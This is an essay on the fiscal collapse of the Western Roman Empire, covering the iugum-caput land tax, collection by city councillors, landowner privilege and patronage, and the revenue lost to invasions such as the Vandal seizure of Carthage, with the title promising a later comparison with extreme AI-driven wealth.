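# The fiscal collapse of the Western Roman state and what it suggests about extreme AI wealth

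## How the late Roman state was paid for and how the West fell

The Western Roman Empire was the half of the Roman state that emperors in Italy governed after 395. It stretched from Britain to the upper Danube and North Africa, and in 395 it still had a standing army, a salaried civil service and a land tax that reached almost every farm. In 476 an army commander deposed the last emperor in Italy, whose government by then controlled little beyond Italy and could not pay for the troops it needed. Historians agree that the money ran out, but some blame rich landowners who did not pay their taxes, while others blame invaders who took the taxable land. Modern governments now face a related question, because they may have to raise revenue in economies where a few owners of AI companies hold unusually large fortunes.

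Much more evidence survives about how the Roman state taxed than about how much it raised. In *History of the Later Roman Empire*, Bury (1923) warned that no official budget figures exist for any year of the later Empire and that every total is guesswork. Papyri have since filled in some detail for a few Egyptian districts, but totals for the West are still guesswork.

### Units of land and labour

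The tax system grew out of a failure of the currency. During the third century, emperors short of gold and silver debased the coinage until the most common coin was copper with just enough silver in it to look white. Soldiers could not live on such pay, so governments fed them by requisitioning grain, meat, wine and oil. Emperors ordered these requisitions specially, when a war or famine required them. Diocletian, who took power in 284, turned this emergency levy into the main tax. According to Bury, he announced it every year, extended it to the whole Empire (Italy had until then paid no land tax) and left the amount open so that it could change with each year's needs.

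Officials needed a steady measure of what each place could pay so that they could divide up a demand that changed every year. They used two units, the iugum (plural iuga) for land and the caput (plural capita, "heads") for people. Bury took a iugum to be the land that one able-bodied peasant could work and live on, so it covered fewer acres of good soil than of poor, and vineyards and olive groves had their own units. Cecconi (2025), in *Tributorum necessitas*, is more cautious. In some texts the iugum seems to be a real area, perhaps 100 Roman acres (about 25 hectares). In others it looks like an accounting index that officials adjusted to the kind and quality of the property, and writers sometimes used caput to mean iugum. Practice also differed between Gaul, Italy, Thrace and Egypt in ways that the surviving texts do not explain. But the principle is clear enough. Each property was assigned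 a number of units, and its bill for the year was that number multiplied by the year's rate per unit.

Assessing the tax units required a census. Gilles Bransbourg, writing in Lizzi Testa (2017), *Late Antiquity in Contemporary Debate*, dates the first general census to about 290–310. In 297 the prefect of Egypt issued an edict promising that every taxpayer could look up the charge on each measure of land according to its soil, the charge on each head of the rural population, and the ages at which liability began and ended. The tax also varied greatly by crop. In the Egyptian village of Aphrodito in the early sixth century, the yearly tax on an aroura (a little over a quarter of a hectare) was 2 carats of gold for arable land and 20 for vineyard, plus some grain in both cases.

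People hated the census. The Christian writer Lactantius described the one held in 306–307 in Bithynia, in what is now north-western Turkey. He wrote that surveyors measured fields clod by clod, tortured owners into declaring property they did not have and kept taxing the dead. Lactantius loathed the emperors who had persecuted Christians, and Cecconi reads the passage as an exaggeration of something real.

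A register could also become outdated, since the assessment came to follow a fifteen-year cycle. In 311 a spokesman for the city of Autun in Gaul admitted to the emperor Constantine that the original count had been correct, but said the city no longer had the people or the means to match it. Constantine removed 7,000 capita from the register and left 25,000, a cut of roughly a fifth. He also forgave arrears, which were unpaid taxes from earlier years. Historians call an emperor's cancellation of arrears or reduction of the tax a remission.

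### From grain to gold

Constantine introduced a gold coin, the solidus, which weighed a seventy-second of a Roman pound, about 4.5 grams, and kept that weight with little variation until the eleventh century. As gold spread, tax collectors began to accept it in place of produce, and by the reign of Theodosius I (379–395) this had become the normal way to pay. The change created a new source of profit, because someone had to set the price at which grain was converted into gold. If the official price was above the market price, a farmer had to sell more than a bushel of wheat to settle a tax debt of one bushel.

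The conversion also tied taxation to trade. Sarris (2014), in *Urban and Rural Economies in the Age of Attila*, describes a loop in which the state minted coin and paid it to soldiers and officials, who spent it. Farmers and landowners then earned it by selling their crops and paid it back as tax. Cities depended on the loop as much as the army did, since landowners could live in town only if they could sell distant harvests for cash.

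Other taxes raised little compared with the land tax. Senators paid a graded charge in gold on their property and made offerings when an emperor celebrated an anniversary. Traders paid a levy every five years, which they found especially oppressive. The eastern emperor Anastasius abolished that levy in the late fifth century, apparently without much worry about the lost revenue. Because the Roman tax base (the property, income or spending that a state taxes) was overwhelmingly farmland and the people who worked it, nobody could move it abroad, but an enemy could occupy it.

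### One year's tax, from the prefect to the farmer

Each year a praetorian prefect set the tax demand by estimating what the government would need. His staff divided the total among groups of provinces, then provinces, then cities, and so on down to villages and households. Despite their military title, the prefects were by now the Empire's senior civil ministers and the paymasters of its army. The West had two, one for Italy, Africa and the upper Danube, and the other for Gaul, Spain and Britain.

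In each province the governor published the tax schedule and supervised collection. City councillors (curiales), who were local landowners, apportioned the demand, appointed the collectors and had to cover any shortfall from their own property. A free smallholder paid the collectors directly, often in instalments a few months apart, and had good reason to keep the receipts. Many tenant farmers never met the collectors, because their landlords collected the tax and passed it on. The collectors handed their takings to an agent of the governor, who pursued anyone who still owed tax. Food for troops stationed in the province went straight to the army, and the rest went to the prefect's treasury. Most of the gold taxes went to a separate treasury under a minister called the Count of the Sacred Largesses.

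Almost everyone in this chain could distort the result, but whether the treasury lost revenue depended on who did it. An invented city with 1,000 units, taxed at 2 solidi a unit, owes 2,000 solidi. If the councillors excuse their friends, who hold 200 of the units, and spread the sum over the other 800, each of those units pays 2.5 solidi, a quarter more than it should. The emperor still gets his 2,000, at least until the overcharged farmers give up. If the owners of the 200 units instead refuse to pay, the city is 400 solidi short and the councillors must make up the difference. If they cannot, it becomes arrears and the army goes short.

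Contemporaries complained of both. In 314 an Egyptian villager complained in a petition that the village heads and the district officer had colluded to levy more than 300 talents without authority. Governors raised surcharges on the pretext of sudden emergencies, and the emperor Julian set severe penalties for governors who did so without the prefect's approval. Prefects could also demand too much. In the 350s the prefect Florentius wanted forced requisitions in Gaul to cover a supposed deficit, and Julian, then the junior emperor there, went through the accounts with him to show that the ordinary tax was enough.

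More laws dealt with the councillors than with any other group. In 324 Constantine ordered cities to follow the governor's tax schedule so that the powerful could not push their share onto the poor. *Government and Taxes under Diocletian and Constantine* (Kaldellis 2023) interprets this as a deliberate transfer of power from local councils to assessors appointed by the central government. In about 365 the emperors Valentinian and Valens barred councillors from receiving taxes in kind. *The Reform of the Tax Collection System in Late Antiquity* (Pergami) calls this a true reform. Each province was to have a list of men from the imperial offices, of good character and sufficient means, who would take over the job. By July 365 the governor of Cilicia, in southern Turkey, had reported that he did not have enough such men. The emperors told the prefect to fall back on the old custom wherever staff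 were lacking, and to keep looking. In this case, a shortage of clerks limited state capacity, meaning a state's ability to raise revenue, enforce its laws and defend its territory.

Landowners could also interfere with tax collection. Some collected their tenants' tax themselves, so the state did not deal with those tenants directly. Free farmers also put themselves under the protection of a powerful neighbour, who might keep the tax collector away in return for payment, service or land. Historians call this patronage, and emperors repeatedly forbade it. Historians disagree about how much revenue the greatest landowners kept from the western treasury in this way.

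Those owners belonged to the senatorial aristocracy, the highest Roman rank, whose richest western families held estates in many provinces. Emperors after Diocletian created many more government posts and filled them largely from the leading families of provincial cities, and high office brought senatorial rank. Sarris argues that these new senators put their gains into land, which concentrated its ownership. Senatorial rank also freed a man from council duties, which made it attractive to councillors liable for their neighbours' taxes. The wealthiest councillors tended to leave, and the burden on the others grew. Emperors responded by making council membership hereditary and restricting members' rights to travel and sell land. Bury found it telling that officials sometimes put a man on the council as a punishment.

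Some councillors found ways to profit, though, and not all of them were desperate to leave. It is also not certain that taxes were crushing. Kaldellis doubts that the overall burden rose much under Diocletian and Constantine, and points to archaeological evidence that villages grew and peasant households acquired better goods in the fourth and fifth centuries. Most of the strong evidence for rural prosperity comes from the East, so it is a weaker guide to what western farmers could afford, but it does weaken the older view that the new tax system itself ruined the countryside.

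When taxes went uncollected locally, the emperor could pursue the arrears or forgive them and hope for prompt payment in future. Answering a petition from the Thracians in 362, Julian forgave part of what they owed, kept the rest for the soldiers and told them to pay in full from then on. Such remissions favoured taxpayers with good connections, who could delay payment until the next one, over poor taxpayers, who could not. Bransbourg, in Lizzi Testa, finds that arrears benefited the wealthiest landowners and some tax officials. He also suspects that emperors' repeated attempts to curb such privileges had little effect.

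### What the money bought

The army was the state's largest expense, though estimates of its size and cost are less certain. The *Notitia Dignitatum*, an official list of posts and army units, implies well over 600,000 men for both halves of the Empire in about 428, but Bury suspected that many units were under strength and that some existed only on paper. He took 500,000 as the lowest plausible total under Theodosius I, valued each man's yearly rations at 25 solidi or more, and arrived at over 12.5 million solidi a year. Bransbourg's chapter in Lizzi Testa gives about 4 million solidi for the entire eastern budget in the sixth century, before Justinian's western conquests. The two figures are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the smaller territory, and Bury's value for a soldier's rations is probably too high.

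The state also spent substantial sums on officials and on food for its capitals. Kaldellis cites an estimate that the central government employed fewer than 1,000 salaried officials before Diocletian's reforms and 35,000 or more after them. Free grain and oil for the poor of Rome and Constantinople took up a quarter or more of the whole budget, according to a passage that michaelgheller reposted, apparently from Chris Wickham's *The Inheritance of Rome*. Rome's share came from a province in what is now Tunisia that also supplied a good part of the West's revenue.

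No emperor could cover a bad year by borrowing, at least not in the modern sense, because the Roman world had plenty of private moneylenders but no market in government bonds and no central bank. A modern treasury that loses a tenth of its income can borrow the difference and repay it over decades, but a western emperor had to find the money within months. He could declare a surcharge, as emperors did in military emergencies, or confiscate estates, usually after a treason trial. Earlier emperors had also debased the coinage, but their successors largely gave that up and kept the solidus at full weight. If these measures did not raise enough, soldiers went unpaid or the army shrank. Defence therefore depended on current revenue far more than it does in a state that can borrow, and a few bad years in a row could do lasting damage.

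### From the division of 395 to the deposition of 476

The Empire had often had more than one emperor. When Theodosius I died in 395, his two young sons divided it again, and this time nobody reunited it.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 395 | Theodosius I dies; Honorius takes the West and Arcadius the East |
| 406 | Vandals, Alans and Sueves cross the Rhine into Gaul |
| 410 | Goths under Alaric sack Rome; imperial rule in Britain ends at about this time |
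| 411 | Vandals, Alans and Sueves share out much of Spain by lot |
| 418 | The western government settles Goths in Aquitaine, in south-western Gaul |
| 429–439 | The Vandals cross to Africa and, after ten years, take Carthage |
| 451–452 | Attila's Huns invade Gaul and then Italy |
| 455 | Assassins kill the emperor Valentinian III; the Vandals sack Rome |
| 468 | A great fleet, mostly eastern, fails to win Africa back |
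| 476 | Odoacer, a commander of barbarian troops in Italy, deposes Romulus Augustulus |

The final date is partly a convention. Romulus's father had driven the emperor Julius Nepos out of Italy a year earlier, but Nepos continued to claim the throne until he died in 480. Odoacer did not call himself emperor, and the Senate sent the imperial insignia to Zeno in Constantinople. Any explanation of the western failure has to account for the eastern half, which had inherited the same tax system and remained a major power for centuries.

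Sarris explains how the tax system ended. The Huns wanted gold, so they had every reason to keep Roman tax collection working. The Goths, Vandals, Burgundians and Franks mainly wanted good farmland, which they got by treaty or by force. Once rulers rewarded their fighting men with land, they had less need for a land tax in coin and more trouble collecting one. They minted fewer coins, trade shrank, and the cycle linking taxes, soldiers and markets gradually broke down.

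That account begins with the invaders already inside the frontier, and it does not explain why the western government could not raise an army able to keep them out or to recover what they took. Perhaps the government was short of revenue because by 395 the great families had already put too much land and too many farmers beyond the tax collectors' reach. Or taxes may have come in well enough until too few provinces were left to pay them. It is also possible that both happened in sequence, and that the treasury would have survived the loss of provinces if it had not already been short of money.

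## The view that great landowners starved the western state

In the 440s the western emperor Valentinian III could not pay for the soldiers he needed, while great families in Rome still lived on the rents from their estates. Farms were evidently producing a surplus, so historians who blame the landowners start by asking why so little of it reached the treasury.

The emperor Valentinian openly admitted the shortage. The British historian A. H. M. Jones opened his article *Over-Taxation and the Decline of the Roman Empire* (1959) with the emperor's statement, in 444–445, that a further charge on the landowner "will crush his last feeble strength". Valentinian added that merchants would sink under one too. Bednaříková (1997), in *Několik poznámek k pozdní antice z hlediska bohatství a chudoby*, a Czech essay on late Roman wealth and poverty, finds an almost pleading tone in another of his laws,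 from 444, in which he asked men of high rank to give 10, 30 or 90 solidi each, according to their grade, in place of recruits. Even at Bury's high estimate of the value of rations, 90 solidi would have fed three or four soldiers for a year.

### Four versions of the argument

The Italian historian Aurelio Bernardi put the case most starkly in a 1965 essay on the economic problems of the declining Empire. He described an enormous state going bankrupt while small privileged groups evaded its taxes, grew rich and turned the country around their villas into self-contained communities, cut off from the central government. On this account, the Empire still had wealth when it fell, but that wealth had passed to people the state could no longer tax.

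Jones accepted much of this but treated it as one of several causes. In *The Later Roman Empire 284-602* (1964), he described senators who owned land in every province, mostly in Italy and the nearby western provinces, and some of whose families had built up vast fortunes. He also counted "idle mouths", people who ate without producing, among the Empire's troubles. As Bednaříková explains his reasoning, a farmer's harvest had to support the farmer, the state and a landlord living on rent, and it could not always cover both tax and rent. Jones concluded that the West fell mainly because of its greater exposure to invasion, and that internal weaknesses made it less able to cope. Halsall (2012), in *The late Roman Empire in the west*, takes Jones's survey as the model of a traditional view that later scholars have modified.

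Readers sometimes took more from Jones than the evidence supports. Senators still owed the ordinary land tax after 450, but a reviewer of his book in The Spectator (1964) marvelled that a rich senator might own several thousand square miles and paid only a negligible sum in taxes after that date. The reviewer may have been thinking of a special gold charge on senators' property, which the eastern government abolished at about that time.

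The American historian Ramsay MacMullen shifted attention from landowners to officials in *Corruption and the Decline of Rome* (1988). He argued that men at every level of government had come to treat public power as something to sell, so that an emperor's orders lost force as they passed from one official to the next. In this account, great landowners matter mainly as the richest buyers. Bransbourg, in Lizzi Testa, is less severe. Officials did live partly on fees from users, which favoured richer litigants, but the government published the fees, so they were at least predictable.

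In *The other transition* (1984), Chris Wickham explained the end of the Roman tax system by the interests of landowners. He argued that feudalism, an economy built on the rents that landlords take from peasants, already existed inside the Empire as a subsidiary system, while the dominant system, the "ancient mode", ran on tax. *Rethinking Late Antiquity* (Rossi 2025) sets out his account of how feudalism replaced the ancient mode. Great landowners had a stake in both systems, since they took rent from their tenants, paid tax to the state and received office, status and protection in return. The tension between the two systems did no fatal damage while the state collected its taxes efficiently. The invasions then tied down the armies that an emperor might have used against disobedient aristocrats, and loyalty brought smaller rewards. Large owners began to evade their taxes systematically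 because, for anyone able to choose, feudal structures were, in Wickham's words, "more solid than the rival structures of the ancient mode".

Different evidence would support each of the four historians' explanations. Bernardi's requires that rich owners paid less than their share. MacMullen could be right even if every owner paid in full, as long as officials kept enough of the money. The double load that Jones described would hurt farmers even when the treasury received all the tax it was owed. Wickham's explanation depends on when owners evaded their taxes, because evasion before the invasions could not have been a reaction to them.

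### Rank and the tax collector

The four accounts share a mechanism, which starts with public office. Jones found that during the fourth century the aristocracy changed from one of birth to one in which office decided a man's rank. In the highest of its three grades, the *illustres*, consuls and patricians ranked first, followed by men who had served as praetorian prefect, prefect of Rome or Constantinople or senior general, and then by the chief ministers at court. Most provincial governors belonged to the lowest grade. In the first half of the fifth century, Jones adds, the *illustres* gained greater tax and legal privileges while the two lower grades lost most of theirs. So the governor who had to collect a great man's taxes usually stood two grades below him, and the great man might well know the prefect on whom the governor's career depended.

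An owner with that kind of influence could ask for a tax reduction. In 430 the eastern government tried to limit these favours. Owners with a special reduction could keep it on up to 200 taxable units, and the rest of their land was taxed in full again. By comparison, the whole city of Autun had 25,000 units after Constantine's cut. The limit would have been pointless unless some owners had reductions on more than 200 units, and ministers evidently did not feel able to cancel them all.

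People could also borrow influence. In 406, the western emperor Honorius issued a law at Ravenna against shipowners who registered vessels under false ownership to avoid carrying state cargo, and ordered that any ship hidden in this way be confiscated (translated in Scott, 1932, *The Enactments of Justinian. The Code*). A later law went further and made every ship above a certain size liable, whatever its owner's rank, religion or personal privilege. It applied even to owners who produced a letter from the emperor, as officials evidently expected some to do.

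Low assessments are harder to trace to the great senators, because local men drew up the tax lists. In 328 Constantine told governors not to let the leading city councillors apportion extraordinary burdens. At the end of the century the prominent Roman senator Symmachus complained that such councillors and their accountants excused some people and charged others more than they owed. Bransbourg, in Lizzi Testa, notes that each witness tended to blame a rival group. Symmachus accused the councillors of mishandling senators' estates, while emperors accused powerful men's agents of ignoring the councillors' demands. Both accusations could be true. A local boss with no standing in Rome might still control his own city's tax list, so assessments could be kept low without a senator's involvement at every step.

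### Arrears and forgiveness

Delaying taxes worked nearly as well as being exempt from them. In 458 the emperor Majorian, the last western ruler to attempt a serious recovery, complained about the agents who ran powerful people's estates in the provinces. In his second Novel (a law issued after the great code of 438), he wrote that they disregarded the taxes and that nobody made them pay because of the "terror inspired by their arrogance".

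Majorian's remedy shows that he thought the trouble lay in how taxes were collected. His law, in the Latin text of the *Liber Legum Novellarum Divi Maioriani A* on Scaife ATLAS, divides the year's tax into three payments, four months apart, so that a landowner who had to sell crops to pay could recover between them. He made the governor responsible for sending the money on and abolished the special commissioners whom earlier governments had sent to collect it. Edward Gibbon, in an extract from his history on Bibliomania, relates that these men were discontented unless their own fees and profits came to twice what they paid into the treasury. If so, only a third of what they took from taxpayers reached the state. This is the kind of loss MacMullen had in mind, and it occurred after the taxpayers had paid.

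In the same law, Majorian also cancelled old arrears, because much of the debt was beyond recovery and collectors used it as a pretext for extortion. But like earlier remissions, this rewarded people who were able to delay payment. An owner whose agent had frightened the collector away came out better off than a neighbour who had paid in full, so both had a reason to delay paying the next year.

Remissions had a further flaw where landlords collected their tenants' tax. A landlord could hold on to the money his tenants had paid, then keep it when the emperor cancelled the debt. Bednaříková, who draws on Valentinian's laws and the Christian writer Salvian, concludes that this is roughly what happened, and that large landowners took most of the relief the government meant for farmers in distress without lowering what their own tenants owed.

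Tax collectors had their own interest in late payment, because they could sell postponements. Cassiodorus, who ran the finances of Italy for its Gothic kings in the 530s, called arrears a sickness in a letter translated in Roman Letters' *Letter 12010*, and warned his provincial officials against putting a price on delay. In another letter he wrote that long arrears had built up for the collector's corrupt profit and did nothing for the taxpayer. His letters are two generations too late to explain the fall of the West, but they show an experienced minister treating purchased delay as a familiar problem.

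An absent landlord might not know which of his taxes were unpaid. In *Letter 5070* on the Roman Letters site, Symmachus complains that he pays generously on behalf of his estates while the agents who run them refuse to hand over what falls due every year. He had every reason to present himself as honest. Still, the letter is a reason for caution about Majorian's complaint, because agents who withheld taxes may also have been withholding money from their landlords.

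### What happened to everyone else's bill

When a district owed a fixed total in tax, one owner's tax privilege increased what his neighbours owed. In an invented example, a district owes 1,000 solidi on 10,000 equal plots, or a tenth of a solidus per plot. One great owner has arranged to pay half the normal rate on all his land, but the district still owes the full 1,000.

| Great owner's share of the plots | He pays (solidi) | Everyone else pays (solidi) | Rate on their plots (solidi) | Rise in their rate |
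|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 800 | 0.133 | a third |
| 60% | 300 | 700 | 0.175 | 75% |
| 80% | 400 | 600 | 0.300 | 200% |

If the great owner holds a share *s* of the land and pays a fraction *p* of the normal rate, the others' rate rises by *s*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*). The divisor shrinks as his share grows, so each acre he buys raises the remaining small owners' rate by more than the one before.

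His privilege also helps him buy land. If a plot yields 0.3 of a solidus a year before tax and the great owner holds 40% of the district, a small owner keeps 0.167 from that plot, while the great owner would keep 0.25. The plot is therefore worth 50% more to him than to the small owner, and twice as much once he holds 60% of the district. He can offer a struggling neighbour a price that it would be foolish to refuse, so he does not have to threaten anyone.

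The treasury's receipts do not fall at first. If small owners can pay at most 0.15 of a solidus per plot, the district delivers its full 1,000 solidi until the great owner holds half the land. At 60% it falls 100 solidi short, and at 80% it falls 300 short. A government that watched only its total receipts would therefore notice the problem late, when few small owners were left to relieve.

The example assumes that the privilege covers every plot he buys and that nobody revises the district's total. Emperors did sometimes revise totals, as Constantine did at Autun. But taxpayers did have to cover for one another. In the East around 500, the government charged the owners of productive land for unproductive land as well, according to an extract on the Ellopos website from Vasiliev, a historian of Byzantium. The shortfall there came from abandoned fields rather than privilege, but other landowners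 had to cover it in the same way.

Western emperors understood the problem. In 365 Valentinian I and Valens ordered equal treatment of all property and all private persons in public burdens. In 440, with a Vandal attack on Italy expected, Valentinian III tried to abolish the tax privileges of the rich. Bednaříková follows the historian Ernst Stein in thinking that he failed. In his tenth Novel, a law of 441, Valentinian wrote that rich and poor alike would help more willingly in the crisis now that he had "equalized in just proportions" what they paid. He also conceded that exemptions for the highest ranks had done other landowners less harm in more prosperous times, which is close to the reasoning of the example. The law is good evidence that privileged owners had been paying less, but much weaker evidence that they paid more afterwards.

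Salvian, a priest in Marseille who wrote in the 440s, described how the same unfairness affected the poor. He complained that when government messengers brought new demands, the leading men of a city voted to meet them and left the poor to pay. He asked these men directly to "at least let this indebtedness be shared between us". It enraged him that the men who put everyone else in debt were the only ones who owed nothing. His account needs care, because he was preaching and wanted to explain why God had let barbarians defeat Christians. But he criticized the procedure as well as the greed. Men who can approve a tax without paying it have little reason to refuse it.

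### Selling up or finding a patron

A small landowner whose tax bill was rising could sell, run away or look for a patron to protect him. Emperors legislated against such patronage for more than a century. In 360 Constantius II heard that many Egyptian farmers had placed themselves under men of rank, including generals, and he ordered these patrons to pay whatever tax the farmers owed with their villages. About ten years later Valens set a fine of 25 pounds of gold, or 1,800 solidi, for each farm that a patron took on. In 399 Arcadius raised the fine to 40 pounds. He listed offenders from commanders-in-chief and former governors down to city councillors, and threatened to fine farmers twice that amount if they sought protection to cheat the treasury. Hardly any peasant could have paid 80 pounds of gold, which suggests that the government had no threats left that it could carry out.

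All of those laws were eastern. Libanius, an orator from the eastern city of Antioch, also attacked rural protection in a speech around 390, though the protectors who worried him were mostly soldiers. He complained that protection enabled villagers to injure other people, including tax collectors. The practice was therefore common enough in the half of the Empire that survived, so it does not easily explain why the western half fell. It could still have done more damage in the West if patrons there were stronger or emperors weaker, but the laws do not show whether it did.

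Salvian is again the main witness for the West. He described poor men who gave almost everything they owned to a powerful neighbour in return for protection. Their sons lost the inheritance and still owed tax on land that was no longer theirs. Many eventually became tenants on the great man's estate, where he treated them as little better than slaves. Salvian blamed the patrons for selling what they should have given freely, but he did not treat the farmers as irrational. *A peasantry in search of a lord and protector*, a Times Higher Education review of one of Wickham's later books, makes the similar point that peasants often looked for a lord because he could keep other predators away.

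Patronage need not reduce a state's revenue. The land can still be taxed, and one landlord can be easier to collect from than a hundred households, provided that he pays. Constantius's law of 360 rested on that idea. The treasury loses money when the patron is too powerful to be forced to pay, as the separate households could have been. The state could also lose recruits, since a landlord short of labour had good reason to keep his best tenants out of the army.

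### Why owners would weaken their own defence

The obvious objection is that great landowners had the most to lose if the state collapsed, so those who saw the danger should have paid their taxes. The army protected their estates, whereas a peasant who owned almost nothing might hope to do as well under a Gothic king. Salvian, as Bednaříková quotes him, called it madness or blindness to believe that private fortunes could survive while the state was destitute.

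But an owner who paid his taxes bought protection mostly for other people. Suppose each solidus spent on the army saved landowners a total of three solidi in plunder. They would all gain if they all paid. An owner with 2% of the land, however, would get back only 0.06 of a solidus for each one he paid, and he would share in the protection that others funded even if he paid nothing. He would do best if everyone else financed the army. If enough owners reasoned this way, there would be no army, even if none of them wanted that.

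By the same arithmetic, an owner with more than a third of the land would gain by paying for the army even if nobody else did, because more than one of the three solidi saved would be his own. Free-riding is most tempting when many large owners are powerful enough to resist the tax collector but none is large enough to pay for defence alone. The western aristocracy looks like such a group. Its richest members also had estates in several provinces, so losing one frontier district would not ruin them.

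In Wickham's version, the state's protection was also losing value. An army that failed to stop the Vandals gave landowners less for their taxes, and unpaid taxes made the next failure more likely. Some landowners could also come to terms with a Germanic king, who rewarded his soldiers with land and so needed less tax. Rossi reports that, on Wickham's account, Frankish kings by the seventh century had so little to spend tax revenue on that they gave exemptions as political gifts. But landowners were hardly free to choose, since some of the land given to soldiers was taken from Roman owners by force.

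Wickham has to explain why western emperors could not win these owners back. He compared the West with the seventh-century Byzantine Empire and several Chinese states, which faced similar pressures but kept collecting taxes. In his view, they managed this by tying the wealth and prestige of powerful families more closely to government service. Rossi objects that this describes the western failure well but does not fully explain it. Perry Anderson, another Marxist historian, argued that western aristocrats had long relied more on their estates than on the state for wealth and standing, while eastern ones had closer ties to government. Wickham later gave chance a larger role. According to an extract that michaelgheller reposted, apparently from *The Inheritance of Rome*, the West fell because its rulers handled unforeseen events badly.

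The best western evidence also dates from after the Vandals took Carthage in 439, when the treasury had already lost the revenue of the richest African provinces. Salvian wrote his complaint after that loss. Valentinian tried to end tax privileges in 440, his law on equal payment followed in 441, and Majorian's attack on the agents of the powerful came in 458. These texts are good evidence that landowners resisted an emperor who was short of money, but they cannot establish that landowners had caused the shortage.

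## The view that lost provinces broke the revenue

The Vandals took Carthage in October 439, and three months later Valentinian III began to withdraw tax exemptions from his richest subjects. The British historian Peter Heather argued, in a 1995 article on the Huns and then in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), that the western government ran out of money mainly because armed outsiders ravaged or seized the land it taxed. In his view, emperors could afford favours to great landowners as long as they had plenty of other land to tax.

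Bryan Ward-Perkins, Heather's colleague at Oxford, reached much the same conclusion in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, published the same year. He stressed that Rome relied on a professional army funded by taxpayers who could afford it, so damage to farms soon weakened Rome's defence. In *The Fall of Rome*, a dialogue their publisher posted in December 2005, Ward-Perkins and Heather both oppose the view that the western Empire never really fell and was only "transformed" as it made room for barbarian newcomers.

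### How losing land meant losing soldiers

Historians usually estimate that the late Empire spent about two-thirds of its revenue on the army, and Heather thinks this cannot be far wrong. No other item was large enough to absorb a serious cut, so the army took most of the loss when revenue fell.

A hypothetical state shows how losing provinces weakens a defence. Each of its ten provinces pays 60,000 solidi a year. The court, the officials and the capital cost 200,000 solidi however many provinces there are, and the rest of the revenue pays for infantry at 6 solidi a man.

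| Situation | Revenue (solidi) | Left for the army (solidi) | Infantry | Infantry per province |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten provinces pay in full | 600,000 | 400,000 | 66,700 | 6,670 |
| An enemy takes one province | 540,000 | 340,000 | 56,700 | 6,300 |
| An enemy ravages one province, which then pays an eighth | 547,500 | 347,500 | 57,900 | 5,790 |
| An enemy takes three provinces | 420,000 | 220,000 | 36,700 | 5,240 |

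When this state loses a tenth of its land, it loses 15% of its soldiers, because the court still costs as much as before. A ravaged province spreads the soldiers even more thinly than a lost one, because the government still has to garrison it. Either way, the remaining provinces have fewer defenders, which makes the next invasion easier.

Some provinces were worth far more to the treasury than others. Britain needed a large garrison and may have cost nearly as much as it paid in taxes, so the treasury perhaps lost little when imperial rule there ended. Africa, by contrast, had few dangerous neighbours before the Vandals arrived, and its taxes paid for much more than its own defence.

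Heather's argument works only if the western state was reasonably solvent before the invasions. Jones had doubted this because he thought heavy taxes on farmers were slowly reducing population and output, especially in the West. But Jones worked from written sources, mostly laws. From the 1970s, archaeologists surveyed farmland by collecting the broken pottery that modern ploughs bring to the surface. Specialists can date many Roman pots to within ten or twenty years, so the fragments in a district show roughly how many settlements it had and when people lived in them. In an essay for History & Policy, Heather reports that these surveys found more farming settlements in the fourth century than at any other time under Roman rule, except in small areas of northern Britain and north-eastern Gaul.

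He concedes in the essay that a crowded countryside can also be poor, and that pottery is no evidence of how high taxes were. In his book he is bolder, calling taxes "certainly not high enough to undermine peasant subsistence". The surveys make a general economic collapse before 405 unlikely, but they cannot show how much more a western farmer could have paid in tax.

### The invasions of 405 to 408 and a partial recovery

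Heather traces the trouble back to the Huns, steppe nomads whose advance had already driven Goths to the Danube in 376. Most Huns still lived near the Caucasus in 395, but by about 420 they occupied the Hungarian plain, some 1,500 kilometres further west. No ancient writer describes the move, but Heather infers that it happened in about 405–408 and pushed other peoples across the Roman frontier. A leader called Radagaisus invaded Italy in 405–406 with perhaps 20,000 fighting men. The Vandals, Alans and Sueves who crossed the Rhine at the end of 406 may have had more than 30,000, and the Burgundians followed. Heather admits that historians have never agreed on the Huns' role in this second wave. The fiscal argument does not depend on their role, because the invasions did the same damage whatever caused them.

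The damage lasted for years. The Rhine invaders plundered Gaul for five years and then took most of Spain out of the government's control for most of two decades. Alaric's Goths lived off the country around Rome from 408 to 410. In 413 the emperor Honorius cut taxes in most of central and southern Italy to a fifth of the normal amount for five years. The land had still not recovered when that relief ended. Heather notes that nearly a decade after the Goths left, the provinces around Rome were paying only a seventh of the normal amount.

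Flavius Constantius, the general who ran the western government from about 411 until his death in 421, won back a good deal. He defeated rival emperors in Gaul, brought the Goths to terms and sent them to fight the Vandals and Alans in Spain. In 418 he settled the Goths in Aquitaine. On paper, the western field army (mobile troops, as opposed to frontier garrisons) had grown by the end of his career. Heather counts 181 units in about 420, or upwards of 90,000 men, against perhaps 160 units before the crisis. But the *Notitia Dignitatum* suggests that Constantius had made up his losses largely by promoting garrison units to the field army. Promoting them required no new revenue, but it left fewer men on the frontier.

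But his victories in Spain also hurt the Alans and one of the two Vandal groups so badly that the survivors joined the other Vandal group under its king. The combined force, with perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 fighting men, crossed to Africa in 429.

### The fall of Carthage

By the late 430s the recovery looked as if it might hold. The general Aetius, who had succeeded Constantius as the real ruler of the West, had driven back the Franks, crushed the Burgundians and contained the Goths. Much of Spain was Roman again, mainly because the Vandals had left it for Africa. A treaty of 435 let them stay in the poorer part of Africa, but in 439 their king, Geiseric, broke it and took Carthage. Heather suspects that the war against the Goths in Gaul had taken every available soldier and left the city with a minimal garrison.

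Carthage was the capital of Africa Proconsularis, a province in what is now Tunisia and eastern Algeria. Von Rummel (2011), in *Between Taxation and Rent*, describes the city as the centre of the system that sent grain and oil to Rome as tax. The Vandal conquest ended that system, although the farms and most of the skilled people stayed where they were. The Vandal king Geiseric could now tax or distribute the productive land, and Rome had to find food elsewhere.

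Valentinian's laws from 440 show how alarmed his ministers were. In early March he gave eastern traders special permission to operate in Rome, to keep the city fed. In June he allowed civilians to carry arms because nobody could tell where Vandal ships would land. Aetius gathered troops, and the eastern emperor sent a large contingent under five generals. By winter the two governments had 1,100 ships in Sicily. In 441 the Huns attacked across the Danube, where many of the eastern soldiers normally served, so the eastern contingent went home and the fleet never sailed.

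A treaty in 442 left Geiseric with Proconsularis, its southern neighbour Byzacena and part of Numidia. The Empire recovered the rest of Numidia and the two provinces of Mauretania, further west. Some grain still reached Rome as a tribute from the Vandals, though presumably less than before. Procopius, a Greek historian who wrote a century later, blamed the loss of Africa on Valentinian's character and on the mother who raised him. Heather's explanation is that the western government was already too weak to attack Carthage alone, and the East could not fight the Vandals and the Huns at once.

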